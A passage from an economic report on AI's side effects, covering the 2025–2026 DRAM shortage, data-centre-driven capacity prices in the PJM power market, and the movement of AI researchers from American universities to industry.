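| Smartphones | −2.9% | −5.2% | +3% to 5% | +6% to 8% |
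| PCs | −4.9% | −8.9% | +4% to 6% | +6% to 8% |

IDC had already forecast a 2.4% fall in PC shipments before accounting for the worsening shortage, so only the part of each PC figure beyond 2.4% is due to the shortage.

Full-year totals for 2026 will not exist until January, but the second half looks worse for laptops than either scenario. TrendForce estimates that notebook shipments fell 14% in the third quarter and will fall another 9% in the fourth, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026). If both are quarter-on-quarter changes, laptop makers will ship 22% fewer machines in the fourth quarter than in the second. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because PC makers bought parts heavily in the first half of the year to avoid price rises. The same site reported a 21% fall in smartphone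 chip shipments, with Apple gaining while its rivals lost ground. Phone sales may have fallen less, since phone makers can use chips they already have.

The shortage affects cheaper phones most. IDC estimates that memory makes up 15% to 20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10% to 15% in an expensive one. If memory doubles in price, the parts for a mid-range phone cost up to 20% more, and its maker has only a thin profit margin to absorb the increase. Apple and Samsung can also secure supplies one to two years ahead. By July 2026, DRAMeXchange was reporting weak purchasing for mid-range and entry-level phones, and it expected phone companies to raise retail prices that quarter. IDC warned that some buyers would get less memory for their money or keep an old phone for longer, and shipment totals do not fully reflect either effect.

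The smallest buyers had trouble getting chips at any price. At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers and the largest PC and phone brands had steady stocks, while companies that assemble memory modules and some makers of business servers faced severe shortages, according to TrendForce's December 2025 *DRAM Market Bulletin*. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, whereas TrendForce expects total shipments to grow. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the supply left for the open market after contract customers take their share.

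In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage to consumers for almost 30 years, and stop shipping those products in February 2026. Crucial's customers were largely small buyers who build or upgrade their own PCs. Micron said it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. The closure did not reduce Micron's manufacturing capacity, so the capacity that had served consumers became available for other customers.

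Evidence on car makers is thinner. DRAMeXchange listed cars among the smaller markets where memory demand was holding up in July 2026, while demand from televisions was weak. A car maker can afford much higher memory prices because memory is a tiny part of the cost of a car, so its main risk is that a missing chip will stop the assembly line. Cars often use older types of DRAM, which the three big memory makers are abandoning, and Taiwanese companies have not expanded DDR4 production enough to make up for the lost supply.

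### Investment cuts, stockpiles and restraint

AI demand for memory rose soon after manufacturers had cut back on expansion. Memory prices collapsed in 2022, and that October SK hynix said it would cut its investment for 2023 by more than half. Micron and Samsung cut production. A factory approved in 2023 would have been ready in 2025 or 2026, so these cuts explain a good part of why supply could not keep up with demand.

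Memory prices jumped when they did because cloud companies placed larger orders in the autumn of 2025. The earlier cuts do not explain the timing, since TrendForce already knew about the shortage of factories in September and still expected prices to fall the following spring. Without AI, the cuts would probably have brought a modest price rise at most.

Stockpiling made the shortage worse. As AI servers spread faster than expected in the third quarter of 2025, the cloud companies enlarged their stocks of DDR5 and began planning purchases for 2026 and 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. PC makers and shops also stocked up. Buying chips before they are needed raises current prices and reduces later purchases. Some of the spot sellers cutting prices in November may have been clearing these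 stocks. But most buyers hoarded because they feared a shortage that AI demand had started, so stockpiling is hard to treat as a wholly separate cause.

The makers' own restraint is harder to judge. TrendForce described strict output control at the end of 2025, and DRAMeXchange described "disciplined production cuts" in consumer memory in 2026. Micron expected a gross margin of 81% for the spring of 2026, so production costs would take 19 cents of each dollar of sales. Three companies control most of the market, and none has much reason to increase output quickly. They are also wary after the losses that followed the last expansion. Some of the retreat from DDR4 would have happened anyway, since makers drop old generations of DRAM as new ones mature.

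### New factories and the crowding-out share

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per gigabyte was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier. If the higher price caused all of the increase in shipments, the elasticity of supply (e_s) was only about 0.026, calculated with logarithms because the price change is so large.

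The crowding-out share then depends on how strongly other buyers react to the price. It is about 79% if their elasticity (e_d) is 0.1 and 95% if it is 0.5. The lower figure fits better because, with an e_d of 0.5, a price 4.5 times higher would have cut other buyers' purchases by more than half, and phone and PC sales have not fallen that much.

The estimate is crude. Makers process more wafers for each gigabyte as HBM grows, so their output rose by more than 4% when measured in wafers, but some of the growth would have come without AI. The unit also matters, because other users can lose three gigabytes for every one that an AI chip gains. Around 80%, measured in wafers, is a reasonable estimate for AI data centres as a whole. By comparison, the upper estimate for venture capital was 26%.

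All three big makers were bringing new factories into use by July 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* for that month. Equipping a new factory and getting a high proportion of working chips from it takes many months, and other sites are further off. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. Goldman Sachs expects the 2027 DRAM shortage to be the worst in more than 15 years, with average prices falling only in 2028, when the expansion adds substantial output.

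TrendForce also forecasts that prices will rise more slowly through 2027: 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)). By the end of 2027, prices would be 8% to 31% higher than a year earlier. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, is more pessimistic and says supply will be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Micron sells memory chips and has an interest in this forecast, because customers who believe it will sign contracts sooner.

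If the factories eventually raise e_s to 1.0, the crowding-out share falls to between 9% and 33% on the same assumptions about other buyers. Phone makers may not benefit at once. Micron has already sold 75% of its 2027 supply and is discussing 2028 with customers, so the cloud companies could claim much of the new output before it is made. If AI demand then falls short of expectations, the industry will have too many factories again and ordinary memory will be cheap, as it was in 2023.

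### How much of this is the labs' doing

Frontier labs rarely buy memory themselves. Nvidia buys HBM to package with its processors, and cloud companies buy the servers and most of the DDR5. A lab that rents those servers pays for the memory through its hourly rate, so its share of demand does not appear in the memory makers' sales figures.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and NAND flash will take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that the companies' spending on memory will more than double in 2027, while their other capital spending will fall by about 9%. Much of the extra money will pay for higher memory prices, so the labs are also getting less compute per dollar because of the shortage.

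Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for 20% to 30% of AI compute. If memory is proportional to compute, they had about the same share of the memory in AI machines at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of all DRAM. Their share of the growth in demand is probably higher. For example, if they start with 20% and quadruple their use while the total triples, they account for 30% of the increase. The hyperscalers buy the rest for their own labs, their other services and their cloud customers.

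In October 2025 OpenAI dealt directly with the memory makers, announcing that Samsung and SK hynix planned to expand production for its Stargate data-centre project. The target was 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output at the time. The announcement included no firm order, and OpenAI's share of AI compute was far too small for it to have used that much memory in 2025. The announcement may still have frightened other buyers into ordering early.

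## Data centres and electricity prices in the PJM power market

Memory chips sell on a world market, but electricity prices depend on the local grid. Data centres use only a small share of the world's power, yet they cluster in a few places, especially northern Virginia. PJM Interconnection runs the grid there and in all or part of twelve other eastern states and Washington, D.C., serving more than 67 million people (PJM, 2026).

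PJM's summer demand peaked at a record 165 gigawatts in 2006. PJM's *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, forecasts up to about 30 gigawatts of additional demand from data centres between 2025 and 2030. Much of that growth will serve the hyperscalers' other business rather than the frontier labs.

### How the capacity auction works

Power stations in PJM earn money both from selling electricity hour by hour and from the capacity auction. In the auction, they promise to be available throughout a future year, from June to May, and PJM pays them for each megawatt they promise. Large users can also sell a promise to cut their consumption when supplies are tight. PJM charges the cost to utilities and retail suppliers, which pass it on to their customers.

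PJM aims to buy enough capacity that shortages should occur on no more than one day in ten years. For the year from June 2028, that means buying 20% more than its forecast of peak demand, because some power stations will be out of action when people need them.

The auction takes the cheapest offers first and pays all successful sellers the same price, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains. Suppose power stations offer 90 megawatts at $50 per megawatt per day, 8 at $100 and 5 at $300. If customers need 97 megawatts, the price is $100 for every megawatt and the total is $9,700 a day. If a new data centre needs another 2 megawatts, the auction has to accept one megawatt offered at $300, so the price rises to $300 for every megawatt and the total to $29,700 a day. The data centre pays $600 of that, and the other customers pay $19,400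 more than before for the same capacity.

PJM's real auction uses a sloping demand curve, so it buys a little less when capacity is expensive, but prices still jump once the spare offers run out. In the auction for the year from June 2024, about 8,530 megawatts of offers went unsold and the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day. In the next auction only 1,020 megawatts went unsold, and the price was $269.92.

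### Four auctions since 2024

The results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). PJM normally holds one auction a year, about three years ahead, but disputes over the rules delayed several, and it has been catching up.

| Auction held | For the year from | Price per megawatt-day | Total (billions of dollars) | Reserve margin | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
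| July 2024 | June 2025 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| July 2025 | June 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| December 2025 | June 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| July 2026 | June 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The last three prices are almost the same because all three hit a cap that PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, extended the cap to two more auctions.

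The December 2025 auction was the first in which the region as a whole clearly fell short, by about 6,500 megawatts. In July 2026 the gap was 6,831 megawatts, or 4.4% of what PJM wanted. With a gap of that size, PJM would have to run the grid with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though blackouts would not be certain.

PJM also reran the July 2026 auction without the cap. The price in most of the region would have been $554.72, and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, but PJM would have bought only 77 megawatts more. That implies an elasticity of supply of about 0.001, compared with 0.026 for memory chips. PJM acknowledges that sellers might have made different offers without a cap. The auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, which left little time to plan and build a large power station.

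The crowding-out share is less informative here than it was for memory. Households don't see the auction price or cut their use in response to it, so both elasticities are close to zero, and small errors in either would change the result completely. Other customers still get their electricity, but they pay higher bills and lose some reliability because everyone shares the thinner reserves.

### The market monitor's estimate

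Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm, watches PJM's markets for abuse and design faults. To estimate how much data centres add to the cost, it reruns the auction with the same offers but without data centres' existing and forecast demand, then compares the two totals. In the example above, it would attribute $20,000 a day to the data centre.

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) gives the monitor's estimate for the July 2026 auction and a total of $29.4 billion for all four auctions. The trade publication RTO Insider gives the figure for 2024. The December 2025 figure below is the total minus the other three figures.

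| Billions of dollars | Total | Due to data centres | Total without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| July 2025 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| December 2025 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| July 2026 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| All four | 63.6 | 29.4 | 34.2 |

The estimated cost due to data centres has fallen even though their demand has grown, because the price cap limits how much they can add to the total. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion, so data centres' share would have been nearer $20 billion.

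Capacity for the year from June 2024 cost $2.2 billion. In the monitor's reruns without data centres (last column), the cost still rose to more than twice that in the next auction and more than four times that by July 2026. Part of the first increase came from Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, joining the auction, but capacity was also getting scarcer for other reasons.

The $29.4 billion includes the capacity charges that data centres pay themselves, so it is not the cost to other customers, though campaigners often use it that way. The figure also depends on treating data centres as the last customers to arrive. Removing the same amount of air conditioning demand from the forecast would lower the price just as much, but that would not show that air conditioning caused the increase. The monitor singles out data centres because their demand is new and growing fast. It accepts that supply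 would eventually have tightened without them, but slowly enough for the market to adjust.

Some of the data centres in the forecast may never be built. PJM bases its forecast partly on utilities' estimates, and a developer can ask several utilities for power before choosing a site, so one project can appear in more than one estimate. If the data centres aren't built, customers will have paid higher prices because of a shortage that didn't occur.

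### From the auction to a monthly bill

A household that uses 2 kilowatts when demand is highest needs roughly 0.002 megawatts of capacity. At $28.92 per megawatt-day, that costs 0.002 × $28.92 × 365 ÷ 12, or about $1.76 a month. At $325 it costs $19.77, an increase of $18. (This leaves out the small adjustments PJM makes for reserves.)

The monitor attributes 38% of the July 2026 total to data centres, which would be about $7.50 of the household's $19.77. The household's actual figure is lower because some of that 38% pays for the data centres' own capacity. Without the cap, the household would pay about $14 more a month.

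The auction price's effect on customers' bills depends on who owns the power stations. A utility that owns its stations both pays and receives the auction price, so the two largely cancel out. PJM therefore warns that its auction total is not the total cost to customers. Customers are more exposed in states such as Maryland, where utilities sold most of their power stations and now buy electricity from others. Utility Dive reported that the 2024 auction could raise bills there by 2% to 24%.

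Capacity is only part of the cost of wholesale power in PJM, which rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive. The auction totals suggest that capacity accounted for about $7 billion of the $23.5 billion increase, since the $269.92 price applied only from June. Most of the rest was the cost of electricity itself. Natural gas, which fuels many of PJM's power stations, was much more expensive in 2025. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs, but the capacity estimates don't include those effects.

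### When growing demand lowers prices

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared retail electricity prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. They found that average inflation-adjusted prices often fell in states where demand grew.

Higher sales can lower electricity prices because much of a utility's spending does not depend on how much power it sells. If a utility spends $1 billion a year on poles, wires and staff and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, that spending adds 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If sales grow by 10% and the utility needs no new equipment, it adds only 9.1 cents. If the electricity itself costs another 5 cents and the new demand does not raise that cost, the customer's price falls from 15 cents to 14.1 cents. If the new demand raises the cost of electricity by more than 0.9 cents, the customer pays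 more than before.

Demand growth tends to lower prices where the grid has spare capacity and new customers pay for any equipment built for them, as was the case in many states before 2025. It tends to raise prices where spare capacity has run out, especially if a single auction resets the price paid to every existing power station. PJM's first very high price for capacity reached customers in June 2025, after the years the researchers studied.

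Large industrial customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do, so a state that gains many data centres will have a lower average electricity price even if no household's rate changes. Data centres have very probably raised household bills in PJM since 2025, although ITIF is right that such increases are not inevitable.

### Why supply has not kept up

Old power stations have been closing faster than new ones have opened. Coal capacity offered to PJM fell by 3,541 megawatts between the last two auctions, mainly because of planned closures, although some units switched to gas. New and expanded power stations added only 525 megawatts, while PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 1,375 megawatts. In early 2023, when data centres were a much smaller concern, S&P Global reported PJM's warning that 40 gigawatts of power stations could retire by 2030.

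New power stations have also waited years for permission to connect. The same S&P Global report put PJM's queue at about 290 gigawatts of proposed projects, almost all of them renewable. PJM has since approved many, but PJM (2025) said in July 2025 that more than 46 gigawatts of approved projects remained unbuilt because of permits, supply chains and changing costs. Their nameplate capacity is nearly seven times the July 2026 shortfall, though the auction counts solar and wind farms at much less than their full capacity.

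Developers who want to build gas power stations face a shortage of turbines, and manufacturers have orders stretching years ahead. Data centre operators add to the shortage because many are buying turbines to generate their own power.

High prices have so far attracted very little construction. New capacity fell from 2,668 megawatts in the July 2025 auction to 774 and then 525 in the next two, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) found that investors are wary because they don't know how much data-centre demand will arrive or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may add to their caution because, although it protects customers now, it limits what a new power station can expect to earn.

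Some critics blame high prices on the auction's rules more than on a lack of supply. In a 2024 complaint to FERC, the Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state offices that represent electricity customers, argued that prices had set records even though the region had adequate capacity. One disputed rule let PJM count supply without including power stations that it was already paying to stay open. PJM has since begun counting some of those stations, but the price still hit the cap, so that rule cannot have been the main cause of the high prices.

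In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's reliability model and estimate that its errors will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and so may have an interest in this conclusion, but the model does affect how much capacity PJM buys. PJM's requirement for 2028 was 3,613 megawatts higher than for the year before, and higher forecast demand explains only about 1,300 megawatts of the increase. The rest came from a change in the model's conversion factor, though much of this was offset because PJM also gave many power stations more credit towards the requirement.

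The $12 billion and the monitor's $29.4 billion could both be right. When capacity is this scarce, correcting the model or removing the data centres could each free enough supply to lower the price sharply. The two sums therefore overlap, and adding them would double-count part of the cost.

### Homes and factories waiting for power

PJM's connection queue is for power stations. The developer of a new factory or housing estate applies to the local utility, which may have to build a substation or a line before it can connect the site. A data centre can use up the spare capacity on a local line even when the wider region has plenty of power.

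In the best-known example, the Greater London Authority warned in 2022 that new housing in three west London boroughs might have to wait until 2035 for an electricity connection, because data centres had taken up so much of the local grid's capacity. The data centres had requested that capacity before ChatGPT was released, so the cause was cloud computing in general rather than frontier labs.

There is much less evidence of similar delays in PJM, where the shortage has mostly affected factories through higher prices. An energy executive quoted by Utility Dive said the monthly capacity charge for an industrial customer using 10 megawatts will probably rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. A bill like that could make expansion unaffordable for a factory with thin profit margins, even if the grid could supply the power.

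### Making data centres pay

Several utilities now have separate tariffs for very large users. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved one for AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's list of requests then shrank from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had never been sure they would build. A tariff like this protects other customers from paying for unused wires, and it should make forecasts more accurate. Data centres that are built can still raise the auction price for everyone.

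On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules. In the earlier example, the data centre could pay its full $600 and the neighbours would still owe an extra $19,400. He wants data centres to arrange their own new power stations, or to buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts, so that their demand no longer sets the price for other customers.

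Under a plan PJM sent to FERC in August 2026, new users of 50 megawatts or more would have to bring their own capacity or let PJM cut their power first in a shortage. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) explains that those without their own capacity would no longer count as demand in the main auction, which should lower the price for everyone else. The cuts would start in June 2027. PJM dropped a similar idea in 2025 after wide opposition. The plan lets data centres claim compensation when PJM cuts their power, and leaves each state to decide who pays it. Chilsen, who works for the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, argues that companies that signed the White House pledge are obliged to waive it.

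PJM also wants to fill the existing gap with a one-off purchase of new capacity, on contracts of up to 15 years. It planned to take offers from 30 September 2026, but FERC suspended the purchase the day before, largely over who would pay. Maryland's consumer advocate had warned that customers could face up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, 2026). PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a new version, which would start on 1 March 2027 and pay up to an average of $555 per megawatt-day. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much their large users have grown. It would charge the utilities and suppliers in each area, so data centres would pay only if states pass the charge on to them.

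PJM may need to buy far less power in its backstop procurement than it thought. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the lower forecasts are right, more than 90% of the shortfall in the July 2026 auction came from demand that will not arrive in time, though customers will still pay the price set in that auction.

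None of these measures has yet lowered an auction price. The next auction, for the year from June 2029, is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026 under the same cap. The monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone it until the forecast no longer included speculative data centres. The advocates say including them could add $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost. PJM's board refused on 25 November, and eight advocates took the request to FERC two days later, according to Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026). PJM argues that the cap already protects customers and that another delay would be disruptive.

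## AI researchers who left American universities, 2001 to 2021

Researchers have no published market price, as memory chips and power capacity do, so measuring a drain means following people from job to job. The loss to a department also depends on who leaves. PhD students do research while they train, postdocs work on short contracts after their degree, and tenure-track professors are being assessed for a permanent post. A department that loses a postdoc loses one researcher, but one that loses a professor also loses a teacher and a supervisor of future researchers.

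A few famous departures made the AI "brain drain" a familiar idea long before anyone had good data on it. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold Google a start-up from his laboratory and joined the company with two of his students. Fei-Fei Li later took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business.

### Matching papers to payroll records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest count, following 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It uses the payroll records behind state unemployment insurance, which cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs and show each person's pay every quarter. Much of the earlier work relied on surveys or on the employers that authors list on their papers, so people who stopped publishing after joining a company dropped out of the data.

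They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, and searched census records for people with those names within 50 miles of the institution. When several people matched, they looked for one whom the institution had employed within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of the author-paper pairs. The method misses people who live far from their institution and some PhD students, whose stipends don't always count as wages.

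An "AI researcher" here is anyone whose papers fall most often into one of seven fields, which include machine learning, computer vision, data science and mathematical optimization. "Industry" means any main job outside colleges, universities and a few kinds of training school, including jobs at hospitals and banks as well as technology companies. A graduate who published two machine-learning papers and now writes trading software counts as an AI researcher in industry.

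### A growing field and a shrinking share

By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. But the whole field was growing fast. Industry had about 7,500 AI researchers in the decade to 2010 and about 18,000 in the following decade, and counts for shorter periods show that universities gained researchers too.

| Period around | Industry | Universities | Universities' share |
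| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 52% |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 47% |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 41% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 35% |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 35% |

Universities had three times as many AI researchers around 2020 as around 2000. The number of professors probably grew more slowly. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, and Akcigit and colleagues think the likely reason is a growing proportion of PhD students and part-time teachers.

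Industry may still have drawn researchers away from universities despite growth on that scale. If the whole field had grown just as much without industry's hiring and universities had kept their 52% share, they would have had about 18,000 AI researchers around 2020 instead of 12,000. The difference of 6,000 equals 31% of industry's growth since 2000, which is a rough estimate of how much of that growth displaced growth at universities. The true figure is probably lower because some students chose AI for the company jobs it led to, and universities would have had to find the money for 6,000 more posts.

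Only a minority of industry's new researchers came straight from a university job. The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Applying those rates to the numbers in the table gives about 3,000 departures over the decade, while industry gained 10,500 researchers. Many of the other new researchers probably joined a company directly after their studies. About 70% of those who left universities stayed in industry over the next five years.

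The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures come from payroll records, which leave out consulting fees, so the real shares are higher.

New PhD graduates also turned towards companies. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched 150,000 people worldwide who had written computer science conference papers with their online career profiles. About 45% of them have lived or worked in the United States. Three years after finishing a PhD, 61% of 2005 graduates worked in academia, compared with 47% of 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

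A shortage of university posts could produce the same pattern. If the number of graduates rose by 73% and tenure-track openings stayed the same, the share of graduates in those jobs would fall from 26% to 15%, even if every graduate wanted one.

### The pay gap

The table gives the pay that put an AI researcher in the top 1% or top 10% of their own sector, according to Akcigit and colleagues.

| Thousands of 2015 dollars a year | Industry | Universities | Gap |
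| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1%, 2001 | 595 | 301 | 294 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | 1,940 | 392 | 1,548 |
| Top 10%, 2001 | 236 | 184 | 53 |
| Top 10%, 2021 | 517 | 186 | 332 |

At the top 1% mark, the pay gap grew fivefold in AI but by only 75% across all scientific fields. The AI figure is somewhat too low because payroll records omit unexercised share options and any later gains on shares.

Industry employed about 22,500 AI researchers around 2020, so the top 1%, who made $1.94 million or more, were only about 225 people. Average pay for men in industry rose far less, from $120,000 in the first decade to $158,000 in the second. Companies seem to have faced a much worse shortage of exceptional researchers than of AI researchers in general.

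The gap at the top also overstates what most researchers could gain by moving. Some of the best-paid people in industry are probably executives, and some may never have had a university job. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared AI researchers who left for industry with those who moved between universities. Three years later, those who left were earning 63% more than they would have if their pay had grown at the same rate as the other group's. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%.

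Before they moved, researchers who left typically earned about $57,000 a year, which is closer to a postdoc's pay than to a star professor's. Those who moved between universities earned about $90,000. Younger researchers were also more likely to leave. In 2021, 6.6% of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of those 40 or over.

Companies attracted these researchers with computing power and data that few universities could match, as well as money, so higher academic salaries alone might not have kept them.

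### What the big companies looked for

People who publish in AI may be more likely to want a company job, so Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, to test whether companies were actively drawing them in. ICLR has published every submission since 2017, along with the referees' scores and the final decision. Among papers with middling scores, some authors get in while others with very similar papers do not.

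The comparison covers 5,826 accepted and 11,963 rejected authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work at one of the six big companies. Because most rejected papers had much lower scores, the researchers gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups had the same average age, education, job history and lowest referee score, among other things.

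Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect reached 9.4 points by the third year among students and postdocs, and was about 2 points among other academics.

A conference's decision does little to change what someone wants from a career, so this is good evidence that the companies chose people for their AI papers. The match is imperfect, though, because accepted papers still had a slightly higher average score after the weighting (6.54 against 6.16), and some of the effect may come from better work. Part of the increase came from people at smaller companies, whose moves took no one from universities.

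Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on the chance of joining a big company only for men. It raised women's chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within two years. In the American payroll data, women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% at universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

### Fewer papers and more patents

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for good with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. By the third year after the move, those who left published 65% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents than expected from this comparison.

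The patent figure sounds enormous because almost none of these researchers had patents before.

| Per researcher per year | Before the move | Change | Implied level after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 2.09 | −65% | 0.74 |
| Patents | 0.06 | +530% | 0.38 |

On average, researchers who left published about four fewer papers for each extra patent. In any one year, about nine in ten of them had no patent. Because patents were so rare, the estimated percentage increase in patents is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 120% to 1,700%.

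The move may not explain the whole fall in papers. The researchers who moved between universities were already publishing more (3.39 papers a year) and earning more before they moved. Many of them had probably just won a professorship, while some of the leavers may have gone to industry because they had not. Those leavers might have published less wherever they went. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the move, which is some evidence against this, but a failed search for a professorship might not affect output until the researcher changed jobs.

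Companies routinely patent work that a university would only publish, so more patents do not necessarily mean more inventions. A patent does at least describe the invention publicly, whereas a company can keep other results secret.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in papers when they compared people who joined one of the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the company researchers were publishing 57% fewer papers than expected from the comparison. The starting point was only 0.495 papers a year, because the data cover 89 selected conferences. AI papers fell by 46% and papers in other areas of computer science by 65%.

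From these results they estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the public loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. The estimate is too high if researchers published more than usual to attract a job offer, and too low if the output of those who left would have kept rising.

A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes too many people could have had tenure-track jobs. Dividing the missing papers by the loss per person gives about 10,700 researchers, and universities almost certainly did not have that many posts to fill. ICLR papers also average about five authors, so adding up each author's losses can count one missing paper several times.

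Still, even a smaller loss could matter for oversight, depending on the field. Publications fell sharply in computer security and robotics, and also fell in software engineering. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that researchers in these fields do much of the independent checking of whether systems are safe and reliable.

### Novelty and citations

It is harder to judge whether the papers researchers still publish after moving are worse. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

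Schneier and Sanders cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Like the patent percentage, this ratio is hard to interpret without a base rate. If one in 10,000 of those veterans moved each year, for example, 1% of the highly cited early-career researchers would move.

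Companies' preference for hiring highly cited researchers could explain some of the later decline. Luck usually contributes to a very successful paper, so its author's next papers are likely to be less successful, whether the author joins a company or stays at the university. Much of the field was also converging on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) during these years, so researchers who never moved may have produced less novel work too.

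Other evidence on citations points the other way. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that companies' AI papers consistently had more impact than universities' papers over a decade. One explanation it offers is that companies hire the best people. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that industry teams got more citations, while university teams did more novel work. Both studies compare different groups of people, so they cannot show how a move changes one person's work.

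Miserocchi and colleagues followed the same people over time. After researchers joined a big company, their chance of publishing work that others cited fell from about 26% to 15% in a given year, but their chance of producing an AI paper among the most cited tenth rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Companies' computing power may help with these highly cited papers, but Miserocchi and colleagues have not yet checked how many of the citations come from coworkers at the same firm.

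Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that a non-trivial number of researchers moved from industry to universities, although more moved the other way. Counting only departures therefore overstates universities' net loss of researchers.

### Students whose professors left

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied how the departure of AI professors affected start-ups founded by students at North American universities. They searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. One did so in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Seventy of the 211, or a third, kept a university post.

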